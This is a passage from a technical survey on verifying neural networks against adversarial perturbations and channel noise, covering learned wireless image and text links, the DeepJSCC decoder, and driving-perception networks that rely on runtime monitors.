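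The classical link combined a standard image compressor with a low-density parity-check code, a common error-correcting code. Its decoder has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues identified the bits the code protects poorly and directed ten times as much perturbation at them. To perturb the learned link, they followed the gradient of the distortion. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB, the learned link withstood a perturbation power of about 0.11, roughly 14 times the 0.0075 that one version of the classical link withstood.

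Their explanation starts from the decoder's Lipschitz constant G. A perturbation of power ρ has length √ρ and moves the decoded image by at most G√ρ. To raise the squared error from D₀ to D*, the attacker therefore needs

ρ ≥ (√D* − √D₀)² / G².

If G doubles and D₀ stays the same, the guaranteed minimum power falls to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues argue that training with channel noise forces the decoder to be smooth, which keeps G small.

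The argument is plausible but incomplete. A small G guarantees little damage from random noise, but the converse doesn't hold. The formula for D₀ averages the decoder's sensitivity over all directions and over many signals. Training can make this average small while leaving the decoder very sensitive in a few directions, and an attacker looks for those.

The measured factor of 14 also depends on how good the attacks are. A learned attack on the same classical link needed a power of about 0.022, three times that of the attack based on the structure of the code. A better attack on the learned link could narrow the gap. These results are consistent with VSCAN's refutations, because a learned link can resist jamming better than a classical one and still misclassify images when the noise reaches a tenth or a third of the signal power.

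### Which layer to defend

Adversarial training could make the receiver more robust. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) compared three places to apply it in a link that transmits text. The first stage turns each word into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. A transformer encoder then mixes information between words, and a channel encoder compresses each vector to 16 numbers for transmission. Slim and colleagues ran PGD after each stage, allowing it to change each number by at most 0.3. The perturbation enters inside the transmitter, for instance through compromised software, and the channel adds only ordinary noise.

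BLEU measures the received text's word overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the score fell to about 0.71 under an attack on the embedding, 0.10 under an attack on the transformer encoder's output and 0.96 under an attack on the channel encoder's output. Multiplying ε by the l1 norm of the loss gradient predicted this order before any attack ran. The product was largest at the transformer encoder's output and smallest at the channel encoder's.

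The table shows how training at two of these places changed the BLEU score on transcripts of the European Parliament.

| Layer used in training | No attack | Attack on the embedding | Attack on the transformer encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 |
| Transformer encoder's output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 |

Training at the embedding protected the later layer better than training at that layer did, and it reduced accuracy on clean text less. Training at the later layer made the link much more vulnerable to attacks on the embedding. One likely reason is that a perturbation of the embedding passes through the transformer encoder, so training on it also makes the layers after the encoder more robust, whereas training at the encoder's output never exposes the encoder to a perturbation. Training at both places kept most of the benefit while avoiding most of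 the harm.

A jammer outside the transmitter can alter only the 16 numbers per word that are broadcast. Attacking those numbers did little damage, and training against the attack brought almost no gain. The transmitter scales the numbers to an average power of 1. If the attacker adds the perturbation after that scaling, a change of 0.3 corresponds to at most 9% of the signal power, close to VSCAN's strictest limit of −10 dB. The text link may be more robust because it sends 16 numbers for every word, while VSCAN's links compress a whole picture into 16 to 64 numbers.

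The PGD attack may also have been too weak. Its step size was 1, more than three times the budget, so each step pushed every number with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the allowed range, and the search couldn't settle on values in between. The scaling problem of latent budgets also affects the comparison between layers.

The benefit of training also depended on the task and the channel. When Slim and colleagues replaced the text decoder with a classifier of positive and negative reviews, training at the embedding, at the transformer encoder's output or at both produced networks that gave every review the same label. Only training at the channel encoder's output produced a working classifier, and it did worse than an undefended one when the embedding was attacked. With the text decoder, the gain from training at the transformer encoder's output shrank from 0.537 to 0.155 when the channel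 multiplied the signal by a random factor (fading) as well as adding noise.

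## An image decoder verified against radio noise and fading

A receiver that has to reconstruct a whole image, not just classify it, needs a limit on how much the channel can distort it. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le and colleagues compute such limits for a learned image decoder. They model the latent perturbation as ordinary radio noise and fading, with no attacker, but a proof for every vector in a region also covers a jammer whose signal stays inside that region.

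The decoder is part of DeepJSCC, which Bourtsoulatze, Kurka and Gündüz (2018) introduced in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*. Their encoder maps pixels directly to signal values, without separate compression or error correction. They trained the encoder and decoder together, with the channel as a fixed layer between them. As noise increases, the received pictures get worse gradually, whereas a conventional digital link works well up to some noise level and then fails abruptly. These results are for typical noise, but a particular disturbance of the same size could do far more damage, and tests with random noise would probably miss it.

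Le and colleagues verify the decoder on one image at a time. The encoder runs once to produce the latent representation s, and the verifier then bounds the decoder's error over a region around s. They measure this error as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between original and reconstructed pixel values. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an MAE of 0.1 means that pixels are off by a tenth of the full range on average.

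### A latent region derived from physics

A radio symbol is a complex number, made up of two real numbers (its real and imaginary parts). The largest of the three systems in the study compresses a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 numbers) into 256 symbols, or 512 real numbers. The encoder scales the symbols to an average power of 1, so the latent budget has a natural size, which it lacks in most networks.

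At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. The noise power per symbol is then 1/100, half of it on each coordinate, so the standard deviation on one coordinate is σ = √(1/200), or about 0.071. As in VSCAN, the noise interval ends at three standard deviations:

3σ ≈ 0.212.

Fading adds a second disturbance. On its way to the receiver, the signal gets weaker and every symbol rotates in the plane. The receiver estimates both effects from pilots, which are symbols whose values it knows in advance, and reverses them. Le and colleagues assume that it corrects the amplitude exactly and leaves a rotation of at most δ. This rotation moves a symbol s_i along a circle of radius |s_i|, and the straight-line distance between the two ends of an arc of angle δ is

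2 sin(δ/2) · |s_i|.

At δ = 10°, a symbol of size 1 can move by about 0.174. Le and colleagues add 0.212 for the noise and let each of the symbol's coordinates vary by 0.386.

More transmission power shrinks only the noise term, which falls to 0.067 at 30 dB, while the phase term stays at 0.174. On the smallest system at 30 dB, the certified error was 0.10 with perfect phase correction and 0.59 with a phase error of up to 10°. Once the noise is low, the quality of the channel estimate therefore limits what the verifier can prove.

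### One rotation shared by all symbols

Separate intervals for each symbol don't capture that all symbols rotate together. Suppose two symbols both equal 1, and a unit in the decoder subtracts the imaginary part of one from that of the other. Any shared rotation changes both parts equally, so the true difference stays at 0. Separate intervals allow each imaginary part to be anywhere between −0.174 and 0.174, so the calculated difference can be as large as 0.349.

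The error grows with the number of symbols. If a unit added the real parts of 256 symbols of size 1 that point in random directions, a shared rotation of 10° would typically change the sum by less than 3, but separate intervals would allow a change of almost 45.

Le and colleagues avoid this by placing the rotation before the decoder as an extra layer. They write the remaining effect of the channel as a complex number h, so the decoder receives h·s_i plus noise. In real coordinates,

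Re(h·s_i) = Re(s_i)·Re(h) − Im(s_i)·Im(h)

Im(h·s_i) = Im(s_i)·Re(h) + Re(s_i)·Im(h).

Because s is fixed during the proof, both lines are linear in Re(h) and Im(h), so linear relaxation represents them exactly. The verifier only needs bounds on these two numbers. For rotations of up to 10°, Re(h) lies between 0.985 and 1, and Im(h) between −0.174 and 0.174. These ranges also include some values of h that aren't pure rotations, but their magnitudes differ from 1 by at most about 1.5%.

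VeriS, described in the previous section, places a known effect before a classifier in the same way. An earlier example is Semantify-NN, a framework from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) that puts "semantic perturbation layers" before image classifiers. The radio case differs because part of the perturbation, the noise, has no such structure and still needs its own interval on each coordinate. So although the fading part shrinks to two numbers, the verifier's input for the largest system grows from 512 numbers to 514.

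On the smallest system at 20 dB, as the phase error grew from 0° to 10°, the certified error rose from about 0.32 to 0.52 with separate intervals but only to 0.33 with the shared rotation. Across all noise levels and phase errors, the shared rotation lowered the median certified error from 0.28 to 0.19 on the smallest system, from 0.43 to 0.27 on the medium one and from 0.46 to 0.27 on the largest.

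Some of this gain comes from a baseline interval that is wider than necessary. When a symbol at 1 rotates by up to 10°, its real part varies only between 0.985 and 1, but the baseline interval allows 0.826 to 1.174. The tightest interval around each rotated symbol would be about a third narrower on average, assuming that symbols are spread evenly over all directions. Most of the gain would probably remain with that interval, since the shared rotation removed nearly all of the phase error's effect.

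### Changing the decoder and its error measure

According to Le and colleagues, existing bound-propagation tools don't support two operations in the original decoder. One is the parametric ReLU (PReLU), which multiplies negative values by a learned slope a instead of replacing them with zero.

The lower bounds for an ordinary ReLU are unsound for a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a. With a = 0.25, an input of −1 gives an output of −0.25, but ReLU's flat lower bound would put the output at 0 or higher. Le and colleagues therefore restrict the lower line's slope to between a and 1. For inputs between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from (l, a·l) to (u, u). Their soundness proof requires a ≤ 1. As with ReLU, α-CROWN can search for the best lower slope by gradient descent.

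The same relaxation follows from the identity

PReLU(t) = a·t + (1 − a)·ReLU(t).

The first part is linear and needs no approximation, so for a between 0 and 1 the error is 1 − a times that of a ReLU. The identity also lets a verifier for ReLU networks handle PReLU if one rewrites each unit as a ReLU with a linear connection around it. Decoders that used ReLU instead of PReLU performed worse, losing 1.78 to 2.22 dB of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the usual measure of picture quality, and their MAE was 23% to 29% higher.

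The other operation is the transposed convolution, which enlarges a grid of features. It places scaled copies of a small pattern of weights, the kernel, at regular intervals and adds them where they overlap. Le and colleagues instead copy each entry to fill the larger grid, then apply an ordinary convolution.

In one dimension, copying turns the entries (x, y) into (x, x, y, y). Convolving this with the kernel (p, q) gives the same result as a transposed convolution with the kernel (p, p + q, q) and a spacing of 2. The new layer is thus a transposed convolution whose middle weight must equal the sum of the outer two. An already trained decoder will rarely meet this condition, so Le and colleagues had to train new ones. PSNR changed by between −0.35 and +0.05 dB, which is small enough to be variation between training runs. The certificates apply only to the new decoders, not to existing DeepJSCC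 receivers.

This replacement may not have been necessary. A transposed convolution is linear, so it causes no approximation error, and Le and colleagues rewrite it in their own proof as inserting zeros between the entries and then applying an ordinary convolution. They replaced it because an efficient rule for the original layer would be difficult to engineer. Users can extend auto_LiRPA, the verification library on which α,β-CROWN is built, by wrapping a new operation in a function and writing a class that computes its bounds, as the library's guide *Custom Operators* explains. α,β-CROWN won the verification competition again in 2026, and its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, lists support for general computation graphs. Le and colleagues wrote their own library, whose bounds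 matched those of auto_LiRPA on standard ReLU networks.

PSNR depends on squared errors, which linear bounds can't represent exactly. The MAE needs only absolute values, which Le and colleagues write with ReLUs, as in VeriS. Adding two ReLUs per pixel value turns the decoder into a network whose single output is the MAE.

### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

Even with these changes, the verifier could not prove anything useful about the large decoder after ordinary training. For noise alone, the bound on the MAE stayed above 1 at every noise level, which is higher than the greatest possible error.

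Le and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, following a method called GloRo. They estimate this constant by the product K of the constants of all layers. A convolution contributes the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a PReLU contributes 1 unless its slope exceeds 1 in size. Copying each entry into a 2 × 2 block doubles the length of a vector and so contributes 2. The final sigmoid contributes 1/4, its steepest slope. The training loss becomes

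mean squared error + λ · (K·r)² / 2k,

where r is the length of the longest perturbation in the latent region, 2k is the number of real coordinates, and λ = 0.0001 sets the weight of the penalty. Larger values of λ ruined the pictures, and smaller ones left K unchanged.

They took a trained system and updated only its decoder for 20 passes through the data. K fell from 215.6 to 25.5 for the large decoder and from 41.9 to 6.5 for the small one. The table shows the certified MAE under noise alone, before and after this training.

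| Decoder | Parameters | Symbols | Bound at 10 dB | Bound at 30 dB | PSNR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7,700 | 32 | 1.23 → 0.53 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.72 dB |
| Medium | 29,100 | 192 | above 1 → not reported | 0.19 → 0.08 | 1.14 dB |
| Large | 143,400 | 256 | above 1 → 0.85 | above 1 → 0.08 | 2.01 dB |

At 30 dB, the penalty made the small decoder's pictures worse without improving its bound. It gave the large decoder a useful certificate where there was otherwise none, but a loss of 2 dB corresponds to a mean squared error about 60% higher.

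The earlier decoders were trained at signal-to-noise ratios between 1 and 13 dB, so they had already learned to cope with channel noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute a smoothing effect to such training, but it wasn't enough to make the large decoder verifiable. If we use K as the Lipschitz constant in their formula for the attack power, reducing it from 215.6 to 25.5 raises the guaranteed minimum power about 70-fold, minus whatever is lost because the clean pictures are poorer.

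A Lipschitz constant could also provide a certificate by itself. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) separates verification, which runs an external algorithm on a network, from certification, in which the network comes with a radius that is safe by design. At 30 dB, the longest perturbation in the large decoder's noise region has length √512 · 0.067, or about 1.52. The root-mean-square pixel error can then grow by at most

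25.5 · 1.52 / √3072 ≈ 0.70.

Linear relaxation bounded the same decoder's entire MAE at 0.08, so the penalty is useful mainly because it produces weights that a verifier can handle. K isn't strictly an upper bound, because Le and colleagues estimate each convolution's factor by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. This is harmless because the final proof doesn't use K.

### What the 192 certified cases guarantee

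The combined test used the large decoder with a phase error of up to 10°. It covered ten images, five noise levels and seven limits on the MAE, from 0.25 to 0.40, giving 350 cases for each way of describing the region. The verifier certified no cases for the decoder with ordinary training. For the decoder trained with the Lipschitz penalty, it certified 19 cases using separate intervals and 192 using the shared rotation.

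These cases aren't independent, because a single bound below 0.25 meets all seven limits and counts as seven successes. The 192 successes could come from as few as 28 of the 50 combinations of image and noise level, and the 19 from as few as 3. The tenfold gain would probably differ with other limits.

An MAE of 0.25 also means a very poor picture. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a receiver that ignored the signal and always displayed mid-grey would have an average error of 0.25. The test is reasonable for comparing methods at the widest phase error, but a certificate at 0.40 would be of little use to anyone who has to recognise what the picture shows.

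α-CROWN's search for better slopes added nothing here. DeepPoly, a linear relaxation that picks each slope by a fixed rule, certified the same 211 cases and took about 0.10 seconds per query, compared with 0.11. Interval bound propagation certified none.

### Noise outside the certified box

As with VSCAN, the 99.7% that three standard deviations cover on one coordinate doesn't apply to all coordinates jointly. Le and colleagues say so explicitly but don't work out the joint figure, which for independent coordinates is 0.9973 raised to the power of their number:

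| Decoder | Coordinates | Noise vectors inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 64 | 84% |
| Medium | 384 | 35% |
| Large | 512 | 25% |

The proof for the large decoder doesn't cover about three quarters of ordinary transmissions. These usually fall close to the covered region, since a noise vector exceeds the limit on an average of only 1.4 of its 512 coordinates. The decoder may still decode them correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

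Covering 99% of noise vectors would require about 4.3 standard deviations instead of 3. Widening the noise interval by this much is equivalent to lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 dB. A bound already computed for 20 dB therefore covers 99% of the noise at about 23 dB, so there is no need to run the verifier again.

The box is also too large because its corners are 67.9σ from its centre, while the length of a 512-dimensional noise vector is nearly always close to 22.6σ. The verifier therefore has to cover vectors three times as long as any that noise is likely to produce. A Euclidean ball of radius 24.3σ would contain about 99% of the noise and leave out those corners, and linear relaxation works with such balls too. The ball might not give better bounds everywhere, because it allows the whole disturbance to fall on the few coordinates that a unit in an early convolutional layer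 reads.

The corners of the box do matter if someone is jamming the link. At 20 dB, the box lets every coordinate change by up to 9% of the average signal power, close to VSCAN's strictest limit of −10 dB. Ordinary noise takes up part of the box, so the jammer would have to be somewhat weaker than that to stay inside it.

### The test over real radios

Le and colleagues also sent pictures between two inexpensive software-defined radios on a 915 MHz carrier. They first measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.4 dB and a phase error of 5.4° using 300 test frames. They then computed bounds for that operating point and transmitted one picture from each CIFAR-10 class 30 times.

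The worst MAE over all 300 transmissions was 0.082, and the certified bound for that picture was 0.128. For each of the ten pictures, the worst observed error was between 38% and 65% of its bound. These bounds are much more informative than the limits of 0.25 to 0.40 in the combined test. Even so, an average error of 0.128 would allow an eighth of the pixel values to be completely wrong. Le and colleagues mention a car that misjudges an obstacle because of a degraded camera image, and this guarantee wouldn't rule out a small obstacle disappearing from the image.

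Repeating the test with fresh noise hardly changed the result. For each picture, the worst error and the 99th percentile differed by at most 0.0001. Most of the error probably comes from the compression and the decoder, and the experiment is closer to ten independent measurements than to 300.

Testing with random noise also doesn't involve a search for the worst point in the region, such as the gradient attack that Zhang and colleagues used on a similar decoder. The largest error found by such a search within the certified region would be a lower limit on the true worst case. The gap between that error and the certified bound of 0.128 would be the most by which the bound could exceed the true worst case.

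The real link also differs from the model because its symbols can rotate by different amounts. It used OFDM, a standard technique for sending each symbol on its own frequency, or tone. Only every fourth tone carried a pilot, and the receiver estimated the channel on the others by interpolation, so each tone can keep its own phase error. If one symbol rotates by 5° and its neighbour by −5°, separate intervals cover both, but the shared rotation doesn't because it uses a single value of h.

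The 5.4° figure is the 99th percentile of the phase errors on individual tones, so 1% of the errors are larger, or two to three of the 256 tones in an average frame. The receiver estimates amplitude and phase together, so its amplitude estimate can't be expected to be exact either. Le and colleagues treat the measured error power as noise, and the noise interval may cover part of both the larger phase errors and the amplitude errors. An amplitude error shared by all symbols would be easy to include explicitly, because it only widens the limits on Re(h) and Im(h). For an error of up to 5%, Re(h) could range up to 1.05, and the verifier would still have two fading inputs.

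### Certificates for pictures the receiver has not seen

The guarantee holds only while the channel stays within the assumed noise and phase limits. The survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) recommends stating guarantees for learned links this way, with certificates that cover ranges of signal-to-noise ratio and are tied to the system's operating conditions. Le and colleagues add that a receiver could compute a new certificate whenever its channel estimate changes, using far fewer resources than the transmission itself.

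The paper's measurements don't support the claim about computational demands, at least on time. A query took about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card, whereas a frame of 576 samples at 2 million samples per second, plus a short preamble, lasts about 0.3 milliseconds. Occasional checks on a slowly changing channel would still be possible.

A more serious obstacle is that the verifier needs the original picture x and its symbols s, which the receiver doesn't have. The receiver could bound how far its output might move under different noise, but not how far that output is from the original. The transmitter has x and s, so it could compute the certificate if it also had a copy of the decoder and an up-to-date estimate of the channel.

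In both cases, the verifier starts from the symbols that the encoder produced for one picture, so the proof doesn't cover the encoder. A slightly different picture, such as one with sensor noise or an adversarial change to its pixels, has different symbols and needs its own proof. Treating the whole link as a single network with the pixels, the rotation and the noise as inputs, as the first section described, would bring the encoder into the proof, but the verifier would then have to bound a deeper network over a larger region.

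The Lipschitz constant is the only quantity in the study that would apply to every picture if it were computed rigorously, but the limit it gives is too loose for a useful guarantee.

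## Driving networks verified only from a late layer onward

Each radio proof in the previous section starts from one known picture, but a car's camera constantly takes new ones. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore try to prove properties that hold for every picture of some kind, such as every view of a road that bends to the right. They study direct perception, in which a network takes a camera image and outputs a few numbers that a controller can use, such as the next point to drive to.

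Driving networks can have millions of neurons, too many for a verifier, and it is practically impossible to write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixel values. Cheng and colleagues address both problems by cutting the network close to its output and verifying only the layers after the cut. They use the region of latent vectors only as a tool for the proof, and their work involves no attacker who perturbs the hidden layer.

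### Why the back part is enough

Suppose an engineer specifies which outputs are dangerous, for example all waypoints far to the left. For a set S of latent vectors, the lemma is:

If g(x) lies in S for every input x, and h(z) is not dangerous for any z in S, then the network never gives a dangerous output.

For any input, the front part produces a vector in S, and the back part computes the output from that vector alone. Since no vector in S leads to a dangerous output, no input does either. This holds for any front part, so the verifier never has to process its layers.

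The set S must contain the whole reachable set. Taking S to be all latent vectors is always valid, but S then usually includes vectors that no image produces and that lead to dangerous outputs. Static analysis, such as interval bound propagation from the full range of pixel values, gives a smaller valid set.

This set is usually still too large, because the limits get looser with each layer and the pixel range includes images that no camera on a road would record. Cheng and colleagues found that verification from the full pixel range always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts rejected as unrealistic. Exact limits would still allow for such images, because the network can receive them as input.

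### Taking the set from training data

Cheng and colleagues therefore run the training images through the front part and record the lowest and highest values of each activation at the cut. These limits form a box, and the verifier checks the back part for all activations inside it. A new image may produce activations outside the box, so a monitor in the car raises a warning if any activation falls outside its limits.

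Engineers call this kind of proof assume-guarantee reasoning. They normally prove that one part of a system is safe under an assumption about its input, then prove that the other part always meets that assumption. Cheng and colleagues give the first proof and replace the second with the monitor.

A single box can be too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring activations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes another option, grouping the training activations into clusters and drawing a box around each. The small network from the first section shows how much the choice matters. Its activations are z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(2 − x), and its margin, z1 + z2 − 1, is never below 1 for any input x.

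| Set of latent vectors | Lowest margin in the set |
|---|---|
| All vectors | no lower limit |
| Static analysis, x from 0 to 2 | −1 |
| One box around training data, x from 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.2 |
| The same box with limits on z2 − z1 | −0.2 |
| Two boxes, for x below and above 1 | 0.4 |

Limits on the difference between the two activations don't exclude the harmful point (0.4, 0.4), because its difference of 0 is well within the recorded range of −1.2 to 1.2. Such limits help when neighbouring activations rise and fall together, but these two move in opposite directions.

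The guarantee holds for an image only if its activations at the cut lie inside the set and the back part of the network receives the same numbers that the monitor checked. The proof is valid even if the training data don't include every kind of road, because the monitor gives a warning when a scene's activations fall outside the set. The guarantee doesn't cover that scene, so the car needs another safe way to respond.

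### A detector for "the road bends right"

The verifier still needs the condition about the road in a form it can process. People label the training images by whether they show a right-hand bend, and Cheng and colleagues train a second network, the property detector, to predict the label from the activations at the cut. The verifier then searches the set for a latent vector for which the detector predicts a right-hand bend and the back part gives a dangerous output. Only the proof uses the detector, so the car doesn't have to run it.

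The basic proof assumes that the detector is right about every possible image. If the detector wrongly reports a bend, the proof covers more cases than necessary. A missed bend is worse, because the proof then leaves out that image. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows the property and the detector misses it. They claim that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network gives no dangerous output on training images where the detector misses the property.

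This figure can make the guarantee look more complete than it is, because γ is a share of all images. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 5% of those, γ is 0.5%. The guarantee then holds with 99.5% probability, even though it leaves out 5% of the bends it is meant to cover.

The detector is also likely to make mistakes on the same images as the network, since both read the same activations. Suppose glare makes the front part turn a picture of a right-hand bend into activations typical of a left-hand bend. The detector then reports no right-hand bend, and the network steers left. This doesn't contradict the proof, and the activations may still lie inside the box. An attacker could try to cause the same error by altering the pixels. The proof shows that the back part responds acceptably to the activations it receives, but measuring how often those activations misrepresent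 the road requires testing the detector on labelled images.

### The Audi network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network that Audi had developed as a standby system to compute a car's next waypoint and orientation. The data came from a segment of the German A9 motorway and varied in weather and lane. The layers near the output contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, so the mixed-integer encoding from the first section represents them exactly.

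The verifier proved, subject to the monitor and the detector, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. This rules out only a gross error. The verifier could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead there. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a limitation of the network caused this failure, but the box could also be the cause, because it may contain vectors that no image produces.

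For some other conditions, they could not train a useful detector. Their detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. An earlier cut would keep more of that information but leave the verifier more layers to process. Monitoring may also favour an earlier cut. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring 3D object detectors, notes that early layers have proved more informative than the final ones in detectors that use laser sensors.

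The study doesn't report the running time, the size of the network or the layer at which the network was cut (layer 17 in its diagram is only an illustration). It therefore shows that the method can prove something about an industrial network, but not how much computation the method saves.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues observe in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that networks are growing faster than the memory of graphics processors, on which verifiers rely heavily. Their framework divides the verification of a network into a sequence of smaller problems and computes the assumptions by repeated refinement. If a verifier can prove each assumption for the layers before it, the car needs no monitor. But such a proof has to start from a set of inputs that someone can write down, and Cheng and colleagues used training data because that set is hard to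 write down.

### Safe regions refined from layer to layer

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already used regions at hidden layers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), but they checked one image at a time, moving from an early layer towards the output. At each layer, they drew a region around the image's activations and called the network safe there if every vector in the region led to the same class. They changed activations only to search for misclassified images, and again there was no attacker at the hidden layer.

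Each region, when mapped back one layer, must cover the region there, so that safety at the deeper layer implies safety at the earlier one. When a vector in a deeper region fails, the tool, DLV, uses a solver to look for an allowed image that produces it, and discards the vector if none exists.

A region contains infinitely many vectors, so DLV explores it in steps, each of which raises or lowers some activations by a fixed amount. The search is exhaustive under three conditions:

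- From every vector it reaches inside the region, it tries every allowed step.
- The boxes spanned by the steps together cover the whole region.
- Each step is minimal, meaning that no change of class can hide between its two ends.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a small network that classifies points in a plane. They tested a grid of nine points, spaced 1 apart, around the point (3.59, 1.11). The network assigned all nine to the same class, although the region contained points of the other class. They found one of those points by using finer steps at the first hidden layer.

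To make steps finer with depth, the method requires that a chain of steps at each layer reproduce every step from the layer before. When this requirement is met, a search that finds no change of class at the deeper layer also rules out a change of class from the earlier layer's steps. The requirement doesn't make the steps minimal, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal steps is impractical. Even so, requiring exact chains made the steps so small that the search took too long, so DLV accepts chains that come within a chosen distance of the right vector.

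*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later work showed a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimality. In the small network, changing each activation by at most 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.2. If a vector has a margin above 0.2, every vector within 0.1 of it therefore gets the same decision, and a fine enough grid can cover the region.

On an MNIST network, DLV could change selected activations in the first layer by 1 in either direction. With up to 40 changes, it declared the network safe at every layer through to the output. Forty activations with three possible values each have about 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to test one by one. Huang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the activations into small groups, called features, and assuming that the groups act independently, so the verdict's reliability depends on that assumption.

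DLV was more convincing as a way to find failures. For most of the MNIST images, it found a misclassification by changing at most 100 of that layer's 21,632 activations, which took up to several minutes on a laptop. It made VGG16 misclassify a street sign by changing 6,346 activations, about 0.2% of the second layer. It found no failure for another sign after changing 20,000 activations, but that search left more than 99% of the layer's 3.2 million activations unchanged.

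### Monitors that tolerate small perturbations

A box drawn tightly around the training data can raise false alarms when, for instance, the light changes slightly during the day. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) builds a tolerance into the box. For each training image, every coordinate at some earlier layer, or at the input, may change by up to Δ. Interval bound propagation then bounds the monitored activations, and the box encloses these bounds for all training images. If a new image is within Δ of a training image at that earlier layer, its monitored activations must lie inside the box, so the monitor cannot raise an alarm.

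"Provably robust" here means robust against false alarms. On a laboratory race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, the average time between false alarms rose from 16 seconds to 80, which is still too short for a car that has to slow down at each one.

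The wider box also makes the safety proof harder. In the small network, training inputs from 0.6 to 1.4 give a box with a lowest margin of 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 at the input widens both activations' ranges to 0.5 to 1.5, which lowers the margin to 0, so the proof fails. The tolerance also helps an attacker, because changing a training image by less than Δ never triggers the monitor.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the same kind of box to recognise unfamiliar inputs, not to prove safety. According to the paper, monitoring every position in a feature map is too sensitive to objects shifting within the image, so its method monitors summaries of each channel instead. A verifier could use only summaries that limit the individual activations, such as a channel's highest and lowest values but not its average alone.

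### When the assumption fails on the road

After a warning, engineers can enlarge the set to include the new data, but the old proof won't cover all of it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses part of that proof. The proof has a set for each layer, and each layer maps its set into the next. If the first two layers map every input in the enlarged set into the proof's original set at that point, the rest of the proof remains valid.

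In one example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and interval bounds limit a neuron in the second layer to 12. Raising the inputs' upper limit to 1.1 increases the interval bound to 12.4, which is outside the set the old proof covers. An exact calculation over just those two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still applies. On a one-tenth-scale model car, a new proof took as little as 0.16% of the time the original took.

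A monitor can also check the network's outputs instead of its activations. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse a system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They leave the perception network out of the proof and compute which sequences of its outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. They consider it infeasible to prove that the network always produces such a sequence, so they propose a monitor to check its outputs.

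*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the assumption statistically. It criticises assume-guarantee proofs for leaving open whether their assumptions hold in the deployed system. Its method models perception errors with confidence intervals, verifies the system using this model, and then tests the model in the new environment. The guarantee becomes weaker if the model is likely to be wrong there.

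*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental condition and bounds the system's error probability as conditions change. Its case studies are aircraft taxiing and a simulated small racing car. Both methods give a probability that the whole system is safe, whereas a proof on a box covers every vector in the box but only for one network.

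### Tampering after the monitor has read the activations

If an attacker adds a perturbation d to the activations z on their way from the monitor to the back part, the monitor checks z but the back part receives z + d. This could happen in a split system with the monitor on the phone and the attacker on the link. Cheng's tolerance doesn't cover this attack because it applies to perturbations that enter before the monitored layer. The safety proof covers z + d only if z + d also lies inside the box. A hardware fault could have the same effect, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan leave such faults to conventional safety engineering.

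If the monitor were at the receiving end, the attacker would have to keep the activations inside the box. The attacker could still send activations recorded on a left-hand bend, which would pass the check and make the car steer left.

If the attacker's perturbation d is limited to size ε, the proof can cover the tampering. The verifier would have to show that h(z + d) is not dangerous for every z in the box for which the detector outputs yes, and every d of size up to ε. The detector has to take z as input, while the back part of the network takes z + d. If both took z + d, the proof would leave out every perturbation that makes the detector miss a right-hand bend.

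In the small network, the lowest margin for training inputs from 0.6 to 1.4 is 0.2, and tampering by ε lowers the margin by at most 2ε. The decision is therefore safe against tampering by less than 0.1. An unauthenticated digital link, as in split computing, puts no such limit on tampering.

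## Using a hidden-layer region to prove robustness at the input

Cheng and colleagues took their hidden-layer region from training data, so a monitor had to check every new image. If the threat is a small change to one known image, a verifier can instead compute a region that contains every latent representation the changed image can produce. If the back part of the network makes the same decision throughout this region, no allowed change to the image can change that decision.

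A training method can also search such a region for latent vectors that the back part gets wrong. In both uses, the attacker can alter only the image, and the latent perturbation is used only for training or proof. The aim is a network that a verifier can certify, unlike in the hidden-layer training described earlier.

### Searching inside a region that a verifier computed

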